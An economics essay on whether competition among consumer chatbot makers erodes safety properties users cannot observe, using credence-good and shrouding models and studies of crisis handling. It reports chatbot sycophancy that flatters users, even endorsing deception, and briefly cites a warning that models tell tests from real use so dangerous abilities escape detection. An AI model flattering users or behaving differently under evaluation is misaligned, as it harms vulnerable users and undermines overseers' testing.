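# When Market Competition Erodes Safety That Users of Consumer AI Cannot See

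## What is a hidden safety property, and why might competition affect it?

A hidden safety property is a product feature that affects the risk of harm but that ordinary users cannot judge before using the product, and often cannot judge afterward. The makers of consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compete for users, who choose mostly by visible qualities like price, speed, fluency, warmth and willingness to answer. A maker gains few customers by improving a hidden safety property and loses few by letting it worsen, so competition on visible qualities may erode it. Competition can also protect safety if enough users learn of a problem and leave.

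Suppose someone tries two chatbots for ten minutes each. Both draft a decent email, and both reply with concern and a helpline number when the person types a blunt sentence about not wanting to live. The person picks the faster one. Eight months later, the person is sleeping badly, skipping meals and avoiding friends, and mentions these things in passing while asking for recipes. The chosen chatbot supplies the recipes without asking about these problems, which the other chatbot would have done.

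Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, came close to making this comparison. With three mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-message everyday conversation and five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They either put all the signs in the last message or scattered them through the conversation. When the signs came together, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 suggested some kind of support every time, and Grok 4.3 did so in 96% of conversations. When the signs were scattered, the rates were 99% for Claude Opus 5, 71% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Grok 4.3. The support workers usually wanted more than a gentle suggestion. Scattering the signs cut the share of conversations that met their standard from 59% to 3% for GPT-5.5 and from 97% to 87% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions,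 filters and memory of the consumer products. A Claude model graded the replies, though a blind check by one of the researchers closely agreed with its grades.

Twenty-one messages represent much less use than eight months. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer use, running 60 sessions at a time with a crisis halfway through, based on chat histories donated by 22 people. The assistant, built on an open Google model, rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it often left out the follow-up and planning that clinicians expected. Such omissions are among the hardest faults for users to notice.

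### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by trying them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. In the usual example, car repair, the car runs again but the owner still does not know whether it needed the new part. Such ignorance seems to affect how much surgery people have. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative.

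Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011) that the term "credence good" now covers two situations. In one, buyers do not know what they need. In the other, they know what they want, but finding out whether they got it is expensive even after purchase. A chatbot's crisis handling fits both. A person becoming delusional does not know that they need their beliefs questioned, and cannot see what a better chatbot would have written. The same chatbot is a search good in its price and an experience good in its fluency, so it makes sense to classify each property separately.

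Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"* explains why quality might fall when buyers cannot see it. Suppose used cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and a buyer values each car at 1.5 times what its owner does. Only the owner knows how good the car is. At a price of 1, owners keep the cars worth more than 1 to them. The cars left on sale are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so buyers refuse to pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners withdraw the better of these cars too, and the average car left is worth about 0.56 to buyers. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

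Unlike these owners, chatbot makers choose how good to make their product, but the same incentive applies. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge by average quality, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. A maker that pays for better crisis handling therefore raises trust in chatbots generally and keeps little of the gain. Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. Brand names work because disappointed customers stop buying, but customers of a credence good may never learn that it was poor.

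### What a chatbot's users cannot see

Six properties recur in debates over chatbot safety. The table sets out who could observe each one, and when.

| Property | What an ordinary user can tell | Who else can observe it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis handling | Nothing until a crisis, when the user is badly placed to judge | The maker, from conversation logs; outside testers, by simulating a crisis after release |
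| Behaviour in long conversations | Their own case only, after weeks or months | The maker, from logs; researchers, through long simulations or donated transcripts |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests) | The agreement, at once; its excess, seldom | Researchers, by comparing replies with those of people and other chatbots |
| Age screening | An adult, almost nothing; a teenager or parent, something after sign-up | The maker, from its records; testers who pose as teenagers |
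| Data handling | The written policy before use; the practice hardly ever | The maker at any time; auditors or regulators with access; the public after a leak |
| Testing before release | Whatever the maker publishes | The maker's staff and any outside evaluators with early access, before launch |

Crises are rare, so most people can't learn from their own use how a chatbot handles one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (cited by Peart and colleagues). Outside testers can learn more by simulating crises. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) held 960 simulated conversations with publicly available products, with the user in an open suicidal crisis. They counted five or more harmful behaviours in 58–95%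 of conversations with Character.AI and Replika, two companion chatbots (made for friendship, romance or emotional support), and in 10–23% with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Such results go out of date without warning because companies update these products without public version numbers. GPT-5.5 did well with open crises but poorly with scattered hints, which suggests that handling each is a separate property and that a single safety score could mislead.

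Short trials can also put products in the wrong order. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked third on isolated requests but eighth in continuing conversations. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 daily messages from an imaginary user drifting into psychosis. In these tests, run in late 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of illness on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four models never did. An earlier warning is not always better, and the researchers judged Haiku's response premature. They also tested each model in only one conversation. People choosing a chatbot don't run 30-day tests. The companies hold far more evidence from real conversations than anyone else, and outside researchers depend on users to share theirs. The transcripts behind *DelusionEval*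 (2026) came from people who reported psychological harm, and its makers withheld the longer-context versions because they could not reliably remove identifying details.

Sycophancy is an unusual case because the user sees it but may take it for a virtue. Peart and colleagues report a comparison of 11 models in which replies endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone. A single user has no such baseline for judging the replies they get.

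With age screening, users cannot see whether the system has recognised their age. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. The replies failed 43.3% of the safety checks, but only 24.9% when background instructions identified the user as a teenager. Recognising age evidently reduces failures, though many remain.

Data handling can be a safety measure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time. A user cannot verify that limit by chatting. OpenAI reports that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% on its default model in self-harm cases spanning several conversations. People comparing everyday replies with and without the summaries had no meaningful preference. These are the company's own tests, but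 they show how safety can improve without users noticing in ordinary use.

Testing before release gives even the developer an imperfect view of a model's safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape detection. They count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a developer will apply before releasing a model. Most such efforts were voluntary.

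### Why someone picks the less safe product

Some users cannot tell which AI product is safer because they lack information in a form they can use, such as an outside audit or a standard test result. Economists call a truthful, checkable statement of this kind "certification."

Other users could find out about a safety property with a quick search, but they don't look and instead choose by price and tone. Longer disclosures will not reach these inattentive users, and firms may prefer not to mention the property at all, which economists call shrouding. A safe default setting might help, as might a one-line rating shown when users choose a product. A rule that makes the maker pay for harm might also help, because it works even if users read nothing.

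Some people prefer the less safe behaviour. They want a companion that never interrupts a role-play with a helpline number, or an assistant that takes their side in every quarrel. Publishing sycophancy scores could help them find the most flattering product. This may not always need a remedy, since an adult who wants fewer refusals and understands the risk has not been deceived. The case for stepping in is stronger when the user is a child, when the preference is a symptom of an illness, or when the harm falls on somebody else. In those cases, a minimum standard can provide protection that published information cannot.

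Telling these users apart means giving people clear, credible information as they choose a product and observing who switches. The result matters for policy because the main instruments are not interchangeable, as Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) conclude in *AI as a Credence Good*. Certification increases the share of users who can reward quality, minimum standards remove the poor product, and liability makes the poor product more expensive to sell.

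### What "more competition" means, and how to judge a case

"More competition" can mean more rivals, easier switching or faster releases, and these may have different effects. More rivals leave each firm with a smaller share of the market, and perhaps less money for testing, but they also give attentive users (those who take a hidden property into account) more alternatives. Faster releases can reduce testing time even if the number of firms stays the same.

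Easier switching magnifies the effect of any difference users perceive between products. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, one of two firms sells a more reliable but slower product, and only a share λ of users can understand the proof of its reliability. If reliability is worth v to a user and slowness costs ℓ, the average perceived advantage of the more reliable product is λv − ℓ. For example, if v = 10 and ℓ = 2, that product is worth 8 more to users than its rival, but when only one user in ten understands the proof, its average perceived advantage is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1.

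At equal prices, the better product's market share is 1/2 + (λv − ℓ)/2t, where λv − ℓ is its perceived advantage and t measures how strongly things like a familiar interface or links to other software keep users from switching. If the perceived advantage is −1, halving t from 10 to 5 lowers the product's share from 45% to 40%. If half the users understand the evidence, the perceived advantage is +3, and the same change raises its share from 65% to 80%. Price changes would make both shifts smaller but would not reverse them.

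Safeguards weaken for many reasons, and a poor safeguard in a crowded market is weak evidence against competition. A case that shows rivalry eroding a hidden safety property has to meet four conditions:

1. Pressure from rivals came first. A competitor's launch or a loss of users has to precede the decision, because a company can always plead competition afterwards.
2. The hidden property fell. Showing this takes the same test before and after, or a written safeguard that the maker removed. One bad score shows a low level and says nothing about a decline.
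3. Visible quality gained. Users got something they notice, such as a lower price, an earlier launch, warmer replies or fewer refusals. If the firm simply kept the savings, cost-cutting is the likelier story.
4. Other explanations fit worse. These include an honest mistake, new evidence that a safeguard did not work, and the possibility that a monopolist would have done the same.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that a monopolist would have weakened the safeguard too. A firm without rivals also saves money by neglecting what its customers cannot see, and it too may want them to spend longer with the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer survey credence-good models in which sellers have market power and others in which they compete, and sellers can mistreat customers in both. Evidence that competition was the cause would have to show the safeguard weakening when a competitor launches and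 recovering when the threat recedes, or weakening at the threatened firm while holding steady at a similar firm that faced no such threat. Few real cases are that clear, and internal documents from the time of the decision may be the best substitute.

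## Why would competing firms keep a safety flaw hidden?

If one chatbot handles crises badly, the maker of a better one could advertise that and win its rival's customers. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about equipment with expensive supplies and servicing. A manufacturer could charge more for the machine and less for the extras, tell buyers that its total price was lower, and profit from the difference. A firm that stays silent should also lose customers, because a rational buyer assumes that a hidden price is a high one.

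Competing firms often stay silent about flaws in their products. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. On Hewlett-Packard's website, finding that cost took more clicks from the printer's home page than finding any other fact about the printer. They argue that firms stay silent because some buyers never think about the hidden cost, and teaching those buyers about it makes them less profitable customers for every firm.

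### The hotel and its honest rival

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, each firm sells a base good, such as a hotel room, and an add-on, such as parking or room service. The firm sets both prices and either advertises the add-on price, at no cost, or shrouds it. Buyers then choose a firm. Attentive buyers expect a shrouded price to be high and can arrange in advance to avoid needing the add-on, at some expense or inconvenience. Inattentive ("myopic") buyers compare only room prices and pay for the add-on when they arrive. A firm that shrouds therefore charges as much for the add-on as complaints, cancellations and the law allow.

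Suppose a room costs Hilton $100 to supply, and a guest who doesn't plan ahead spends $20 on add-ons that cost Hilton nothing. If no guests plan ahead, competition pushes the room price down to $80, and Hilton breaks even. A rival called Transparent now charges $100 for a room, gives the add-ons away and warns everyone about Hilton's charges. Guests who hear the warning can avoid those charges by bringing a phone or taking a taxi, which costs them $10 in money and trouble. Staying at Hilton then costs them $90 in all, which is $10 less than before and $10 less than staying at Transparent, so they stay at Hilton and Transparent gains no business from its warning.

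The result depends on how many guests are inattentive. If their share is α, add-ons bring in an average of 20α dollars per guest, and competition lowers the room price to 100 − 20α dollars. An attentive guest also spends $10 to avoid the add-ons, so their stay costs 110 − 20α dollars. That is less than Transparent's $100 when more than half of guests are inattentive.

| Share of guests who are inattentive | Hilton's room price | Total for an inattentive guest | Total for an attentive guest | Attentive guest's choice |
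|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 (once warned) | Hilton |
| 60% | $88 | $108 | $98 | Hilton |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 | Either |
| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 | Transparent |

In general, shrouding can survive competition when the share of customers who are inattentive exceeds e/p̄, where e is the cost of avoiding the add-on and p̄ is the highest price a firm can charge for it. In the hotel example, this threshold is 10/20, or one half. Below the threshold, firms advertise their add-on prices. Hotels would charge $90 for the room and $10 for the add-ons, and nobody would bother to avoid the add-ons.

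When 60% of guests are inattentive, Hilton loses $12 on each attentive guest and makes $8 on each inattentive one. It would like to turn attentive guests away but can't identify them. Teaching a guest about add-ons turns a profitable customer into a loss-making one, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing". Shrouding doesn't make the hotels rich, because competition forces them to return the add-on revenue through cheaper rooms. But inattentive guests pay $10 more than attentive ones, and attentive guests waste effort avoiding services that cost nothing to provide.

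Gabaix and Laibson mention two more reasons firms stay silent, and both seem to apply to chatbots. Some buyers would leave the market if they knew the full cost, and a warning may lead buyers to think about the problem only when considering the firm that raised it. A company that advertises how its chatbot handles crises reminds people that chatbots, including its own, can fail in a crisis. The threshold also applies to each attribute separately, so a firm could advertise one safety property and say nothing about another.

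The evidence supports parts of this account. Surveys show that buyers overlook costs, and one study found that bank customers paid fewer add-on fees the longer they had been with the bank, as one would expect if they were learning. Neither finding shows that the curse of debiasing keeps rivals quiet. Gabaix and Laibson suggested testing whether shrouding is more common in markets where attentive buyers gain more from the cheap base good than they lose by avoiding the add-on.

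### When the visible price cannot fall

Competition returns the hidden revenue to Hilton's guests because the room price can keep falling. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) models a market where the visible price has a floor and buyers cannot avoid the hidden charge even if they know about it. Once the visible price reaches the floor, a firm can win more customers only by revealing the hidden charges and offering lower ones. But customers then learn that the product costs more than they thought, and some may not buy it from anyone.

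Suppose serving a customer costs $10, the visible price is zero and cannot go lower, and the hidden charge is $25. Each customer then brings a profit of $15. If the product is worth $12 to customers, a firm that reveals the charges can win the whole market, but it can charge no more than $12 in total, which leaves it at most $2 per customer. With seven equal firms, each earns about $2.14 per customer in the market by keeping the charges hidden, so none reveals them. With eight, each would earn only about $1.88, so one reveals the charges and prices drop to cost.

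Now suppose the product is worth only $8 to customers, less than it costs to supply. No informed customer would pay enough to cover the cost, so no firm can gain by revealing the flaw, however many firms compete. Deception is therefore most likely to last when a product is worth less than it costs to supply. Customers who notice the flaw don't put pressure on firms to reveal it, because they already avoid the product.

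A better product on the same market can also protect the worse one from exposure. Informed customers would move to the better product, but if competition has cut its price to cost, no firm profits from sending them there. A firm that specialises in the better product and earns a good margin on it is an exception. Heidhues and colleagues give the example of Vanguard, which sells low-cost index funds and has tried for decades to teach investors about fees. But its margins are thin, and in 1999 it spent only $8 million on advertising while managing $442 billion. By the same reasoning, a chatbot maker with a good safety record would expose its rivals' flaws only if the customers it won were worth more than its own share of the profits from keeping those flaws hidden.

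Some evidence fits the idea of a price floor. If firms compete away all their hidden revenue, a cap on hidden fees should push up other prices. A 2009 US law capped several credit card fees, and Heidhues and colleagues cite two studies that found no offsetting rise in the fees it did not cap. They also infer that actively managed mutual funds must be poor value, since otherwise some small fund would have cut its fees and told investors why. That inference depends on their model being right, and other economists dispute it.

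A price floor also changes what firms choose to invent. *Exploitative Innovation* (2016), by the same three economists, compares improvements that customers value with new ways to charge them unnoticed, in a market where rivals can copy both. When the visible price is stuck at its floor, an improvement that rivals copy earns its inventor nothing, because it allows neither a higher price nor a larger market share. A hidden charge remains profitable after rivals copy it, because every firm's margin rises and none can cut its visible price to compete the gain away. The inventor may even want rivals to copy the charge, since they are less likely to expose it if they profit from it too. For chatbots, this would favour features that prolong paid use without users noticing over a better crisis protocol that competitors could adopt within weeks.

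### Is a free chatbot at the floor?

The visible price of a free chatbot is zero. It doesn't go lower because a company that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and used something else. Heidhues and colleagues derive the price floor from this problem. It looks acute for chatbots, because people who already have other chatbots might open an account for the payment and never use it. In the survey of active users behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), more than four in five respondents had two or more chatbot platforms, and more than half had at least three.

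However, a price floor of zero binds only if a free user brings in more than they cost to serve, whether through advertising, data or a later subscription. Each reply uses computing power, so a heavy free user may well lose the company money. In that case the company has no surplus to protect by staying silent, and the hotel model is the better guide. Makers can also compete without cutting the price, by offering free users more messages or a better model. Credit card companies do something similar when they give cash back on spending, which rewards people for using the card, not just holding it. Such offers could use up the hidden revenue until the floor no longer mattered. The floor also matters less for paid plans, which can always get cheaper.

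Heidhues and colleagues regard surprisingly large profits in a crowded market as the telltale sign that a price floor is binding. For chatbots, the relevant figure would be what firms earn from free users alone, minus the cost of serving them.

Users may suspect that a free product has a catch. *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (2024) models buyers who vaguely understand that a low headline price tends to come with a high hidden charge. But when every rival product is free, users can't tell from the price which one has the worst catch.

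### When cheap headline prices favour the worse product

So far the products have had a fixed quality. *Excessive Competition on Headline Prices* (Inderst and Obradovits, 2023) lets firms choose quality and finds that stronger competition can lower it. This happens only if the hidden charge is large enough and buyers think in proportions, so that saving $5 on a $20 item feels bigger than saving $5 on a $100 item.

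The working paper *Excessive Competition for Headline Prices* (2016) shows why with an example, whose dollar amounts are multiplied by 100 here. A good product is worth $100 and costs $70 to make, while a poor one is worth $50 and costs $40. If firms sell both at cost and hide nothing, the good one offers $1.43 of value per dollar and the poor one $1.25, so buyers choose the good one. If both firms instead hide a $35 charge and cut their headline prices by the same amount, to $35 and $5, the good product offers about $2.86 of value per headline dollar and the poor one $10. Buyers switch to the poor product, though its quality and full price haven't changed. They do so whenever the hidden charge exceeds $10.

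Inderst and Obradovits measure competition by the share of buyers who compare offers at all. With a hidden charge of $35, their formulas give only good products when 40% of buyers compare, some poor ones at 60%, and only good ones again at 70%. At 70%, the maker of a good product would gain by revealing the hidden charges, because headline prices would rise again and its quality would once more matter to buyers. Rivals foresee this and don't offer poor quality in the first place. The prospect of disclosure deters them only if the hidden charge is not too large, so Inderst and Obradovits conclude that competition needs consumer protection alongside it.

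The paper extends the argument to firms that quietly shift costs onto customers through products that malfunction, a problem similar to a safety flaw. A chatbot maker that saves money on safeguards can offer a cheaper subscription, and the discount looks larger when subscription prices are already low. The argument hardly applies to free chatbots, because value per dollar is undefined at a price of zero.

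*Competition in search markets with naive consumers* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2022) shows how competition can favour inferior products even without hidden charges. In its model, firms can design inferior products to appeal to buyers who misjudge quality. As searching becomes easier, the share of superior products falls towards zero, probably because naive buyers can more easily find whatever looks best, and firms have designed the inferior products to look best. This is troubling for consumer AI, where users can try a rival by opening another browser tab.

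### From hidden fees to hidden hazards

Most of these models concern money, and a fee transfers money from the customer to the firm. When a guest overpays $20 for parking, the hotel gains $20, and competition can return it through a lower room price. Suppose a chatbot maker saves $1 per user each month by leaving out a safeguard that would have prevented an average of $10 in harm. Competition can return the $1 to users, but nobody gains the other $9. A hidden hazard can therefore do more damage than a hidden fee of the same size, even in a highly competitive market.

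A chatbot maker also has a weaker motive to worsen a safety flaw than a hotel has to raise its parking fee. The hotel wants the fee as high as possible because every extra dollar is income. The chatbot maker gains only from what it saves or from what users like about the riskier product, such as fewer refusals, and not from the harm itself. Once those gains run out, it has no reason to make the product more dangerous.

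The closest match in the theory is an extension by Heidhues and colleagues in which buyers overestimate a product's value. Firms stay silent under the same condition as before, because that condition depends on the product's true value. If the harm pushes that value below the cost of supply, no firm can profit by disclosing it. This could describe a companion chatbot that draws an isolated person further from other people. It seems a poor description of a general assistant that most people find useful, since firms can still profit from customers who know about the harm.

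In one respect, a robust user of a permissive chatbot is like the attentive guest who avoids the parking fee. The robust user enjoys frank answers and uninterrupted role-play, while a vulnerable user of the same product bears the harm. But the guest avoids the fee by knowing about it, whereas the robust user avoids the harm mainly through good health or luck. A vulnerable user might read every warning and still be harmed. Some could protect themselves, for instance by asking the chatbot only for recipes and taking their troubles to a friend, but a person in crisis may not manage even that. The harm to vulnerable users also doesn't subsidize anyone else's subscription, unless those users also spend more time or money on the product.

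This weakens the curse of debiasing. Transparent's warning failed because informed guests still preferred Hilton, but an informed vulnerable user would prefer the safer chatbot, so its maker could win over the people at risk. But they may not think the warning applies to them. Suppose that one user in 100 suffers harm worth $1,000 a month, an average of $10 per user, and that the permissive chatbot is otherwise worth $5 a month more to everyone. Users who think their risk is average will switch to the safer product. Those who think their risk is only a third of the average will expect to lose $3.33 a month and stay. Robust users who judge their risk correctly will also stay. A truthful advertisement could then persuade few customers to switch, and many of those at risk would stay with the permissive chatbot.

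People can also learn to protect themselves, though this takes time and attention. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) models customers who misjudge their future self-control but can make an effort to become wiser. A monopolist holds back somewhat, because harsher contracts prompt more customers to make that effort. A firm with rivals can't hold back this way, because a competitor would win over its naive customers with a deal that looks better. Competition can therefore deepen the exploitation of those who remain naive, and can even leave customers worse off overall while more of them become wary. If chatbot users grew more guarded, that alone would not show that the market was fixing the problem.

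Chatbot makers may also be able to tell their customers apart, which Hilton can't. *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2015) shows that usage data are valuable when they reveal which existing customers are naive, because firms can then make each type a different offer. Chatbots with user accounts can go further and vary their replies from person to person. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) includes this possibility in its model of the market. A maker could use it to protect people who show signs of distress without annoying anyone else, which would largely remove the conflict between robust and vulnerable users. It could also use the same data to find the users who are easiest to keep talking.

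A safety flaw is also harder to prove than a hidden fee. In the fee models, a firm reveals a price at little or no cost, and the customers it reaches believe it. That is optimistic even for fees. Gabaix and Laibson point out that ink cost per page sums up a printer, while no single number sums up a bank's charges, which makes disclosure laws hard to write. A chatbot's safety is even harder to sum up because single replies reveal so little of it, as *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, also points out. A rival that publishes one alarming transcript has therefore shown very little, and the accused company can respond with a reassuring one. Bank customers can learn about fees from their statements, but users may never learn from experience how well a chatbot handles crises, because crisis handling is a credence good.

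The analogy fails altogether when the firm doesn't know about the risk. Gabaix and Laibson define a shrouded attribute as one that a firm hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. A hotel knows what it charges for parking, but tests before release give a chatbot maker a less certain picture of its product's risks, as *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, also warns. A firm that has missed a risk is not concealing it, though competition may still influence how hard the firm looks. A long test costs money and delays a launch, so the firm has little commercial reason to run one if users would not notice a good result and a bad result might leak.

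## Does adding rivals make hidden safety worse?

Adding rivals can raise or lower hidden safety, and it can help some users while harming others. The effect depends largely on how many users can judge the hidden property and how much a firm loses when people discover a flaw. The fee models cover whether firms would reveal a flaw that already exists. Other models cover how often firms choose the flawed product, and how that changes when a third or a tenth firm enters the market.

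### When only some buyers can see quality

*Inattentive Consumers and Product Quality* (Armstrong and Chen, 2007 draft, published 2009) models a market with N identical firms. Each firm can sell a good product, which costs c to make and is worth v to a buyer, or cheat by selling a poor one, which costs nothing to make and is worth nothing. Every buyer sees the prices, but only a share λ also see quality. The others assume that every product is good and buy the cheapest.

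No firm can settle on one policy. If all its rivals were honest, it could cheat, charge slightly less and win every inattentive buyer. If all its rivals cheated, it could sell a good product to the attentive buyers at the full price v. So each firm cheats with some probability P, at which cheating and honesty pay equally well. Cheats always charge less than honest firms. If p₁ is the price that separates the two groups, three strategies must earn the same expected profit:

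- An honest firm that charges v sells only to attentive buyers, and only if every rival cheats. It expects λ(v − c)P^(N−1).
- A cheat that charges p₁ sells only to inattentive buyers, and only if every rival is honest. It expects (1 − λ)p₁(1 − P)^(N−1).
- An honest firm that charges p₁ sells to all the attentive buyers, and to the inattentive ones too if no rival cheats. It expects (p₁ − c)[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − P)^(N−1)].

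Let D = P^(N−1) be the chance that every rival cheats, H = (1 − P)^(N−1) the chance that every rival is honest, and x = (1 − λ)/λ the number of inattentive buyers for each attentive one. Setting the three profits equal and eliminating p₁ gives an equation that determines P:

D/H = x(1 + xH) × c/(v − c)

With c = $1 and v = $2, the solutions are as follows.

| Number of firms | 90% attentive: chance that a firm cheats | 90% attentive: chance that an inattentive buyer gets the good product | 10% attentive: chance that a firm cheats | 10% attentive: chance that an inattentive buyer gets the good product |
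|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 79% | 93% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 26% | 41% | 78% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 10% | 64% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 44% | 0.3% | 56% | 0.03% |

More rivals make each firm less honest when most buyers are attentive, and more honest when few are. In both cases P approaches one half. A firm that cheats makes sales only if no rival undercuts it with another poor product, while an honest firm can charge the full price only if all its rivals cheat. If each of nine rivals cheated 40% of the time, all nine would be honest about 1% of the time and all nine would cheat only 0.03% of the time. Cheating would then be more profitable even if inattentive buyers were just a tenth of the market, so more firms would cheat. Once there are many firms, P rises with each new one if λ is above c/v, which is one half in this example, and falls if λ is below it.

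Inattentive buyers do badly in both cases. They buy the cheapest product, and any firm that cheats charges less than every honest firm, so they get the good product only if nobody cheats. The chance of that is (1 − P)^N. Each new firm is one more possible cheat, and this soon outweighs any fall in each firm's chance of cheating, P. When only 10% of buyers are attentive, the chance that nobody cheats rises briefly, from 0.4% with two firms to 1% with three, because P falls so steeply. With ten firms it is almost zero.

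Attentive buyers need only one honest firm to buy from. When they make up 10% of the market, the chance that at least one firm is honest rises from 13% with two firms to 99.7% with ten. When they make up 90% and there are few firms, they also protect inattentive buyers, because firms that want attentive buyers' business rarely cheat. Most of that protection disappears as more firms enter. An average safety score across firms could hide this change because it wouldn't show which firms inattentive buyers had chosen.

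Armstrong and Chen find that with many firms, the price of the poor product falls almost to zero, so inattentive buyers lose very little money. When few buyers are attentive, the inattentive ones are better off with many firms than with two, which would charge them more for a worthless product. Low prices do not offer the same protection against a hidden hazard, because an unsafe chatbot does no less harm when it is free.

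The 0.3% figure may also overstate the danger. The equation for P stays the same if everyone sees quality but a share 1 − λ of buyers lose nothing by choosing the poor product. Robust chatbot users lose nothing from poor crisis handling, so only the vulnerable users who choose the poor product suffer.

The prediction that half of all firms cheat is less certain than the prediction that inattentive buyers get the poor product. With four or more firms, there can also be an outcome where at least two firms sell the good product at cost and at least two give the poor one away. The share of cheats could then be almost anything, but inattentive buyers always get the poor product. Armstrong and Chen think their model best suits things people buy rarely, such as life insurance, because regular customers would learn to distrust low prices. People use chatbots daily, but this teaches them little about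 how chatbots handle crises, so the model may still apply.

### What replaces the price when chatbots are free

When the price is stuck at zero, a maker can still put the money it saves by cutting safety into things that inattentive users notice, such as faster replies. Some cuts also improve what users notice directly. For example, removing a safeguard that refuses requests makes a chatbot answer more of them.

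*Beyond Benchmarks* reports a survey in which ChatGPT attracted people by its interface, Claude by the quality of its answers, DeepSeek by word of mouth and Grok by its content policy. Content filtering was one of the two most common complaints. The respondents came mainly from technology forums, so other users may have different priorities. Still, their answers suggest that chatbot users have different tastes, whereas the inattentive buyers in Armstrong and Chen's market all prefer the lowest price. A safe chatbot with a good interface can therefore keep many people who know nothing about its safety. If inattentive buyers picked at random among ten firms that each cheated 44% of the time, 56% of them would get the good product, compared with 0.3% if they all chose the cheapest. Firms would change how often they cheat in such a market, so this comparison shows only how much the result depends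 on all buyers wanting the same thing.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free platforms that earn money from users' attention and choose how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but people who do join spend more time on it. Rivals make it easier for people to refuse a bad platform, which encourages restraint, but they also let each platform gain attention by taking it from others, which encourages more addictive design. The second effect is stronger when attention is scarce, because people who already spend all the time they have can only move it from one platform to another. When people have time to spare, a platform without rivals can be highly addictive and still keep its users, so competition helps them.

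People in this model know how addictive a platform is before they join. If they didn't, platforms would have less reason for restraint, and competition would probably have worse effects. Ichihashi and Kim also find that platforms that earn only from a fixed fee choose not to be addictive at all, because they gain nothing from extra use. A companion chatbot with a flat monthly subscription is closer to this case than one that sells advertising, though its maker may still want users to grow attached enough to renew.

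Competition can work well when users can see the feature. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI search service that decides which answers should carry advertising. Stronger outside competition pushes the service towards answers without advertising, because users become harder to keep and a good experience makes them more likely to subscribe later. The same pressure would not necessarily restore a missing safeguard, because users would not notice its absence as readily as they notice advertisements.

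### How much a good name has to be worth

In Armstrong and Chen's model, each firm sells only once, so nobody can punish it later for cheating. A chatbot maker hopes to keep its users for years and could lose them in a scandal. Concern for its reputation might therefore protect hidden safety even if few users check it beforehand.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this threat is strong enough to stop firms from cheating. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality, but that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Even then, firms always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because they lose no profit when customers leave. A firm keeps its promises only if its continuing profit from doing so is worth more than the quick gain from cheating.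 Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

The profit needed is easy to calculate. Suppose a maker earns a profit of m per user each year while it keeps its product safe. It could save Δ per user each year by cutting a hidden safeguard, and each year there is a chance q that people find out and leave for good. At an interest rate of r, a profit of m every year is worth m/r today. A one-year cut gains Δ and puts m/r at risk with probability q, so it does not pay if q × m/r is at least Δ. Rearranged, the condition is:

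m ≥ r × Δ/q

If r is 10% and Δ is $10, the maker needs a yearly profit of $1 per user when discovery is certain, $10 when the yearly chance of discovery is 10%, and $100 when it is 1%. A subscription of $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so a $100 profit would be more than 40% of revenue. A free user probably brings in far less.

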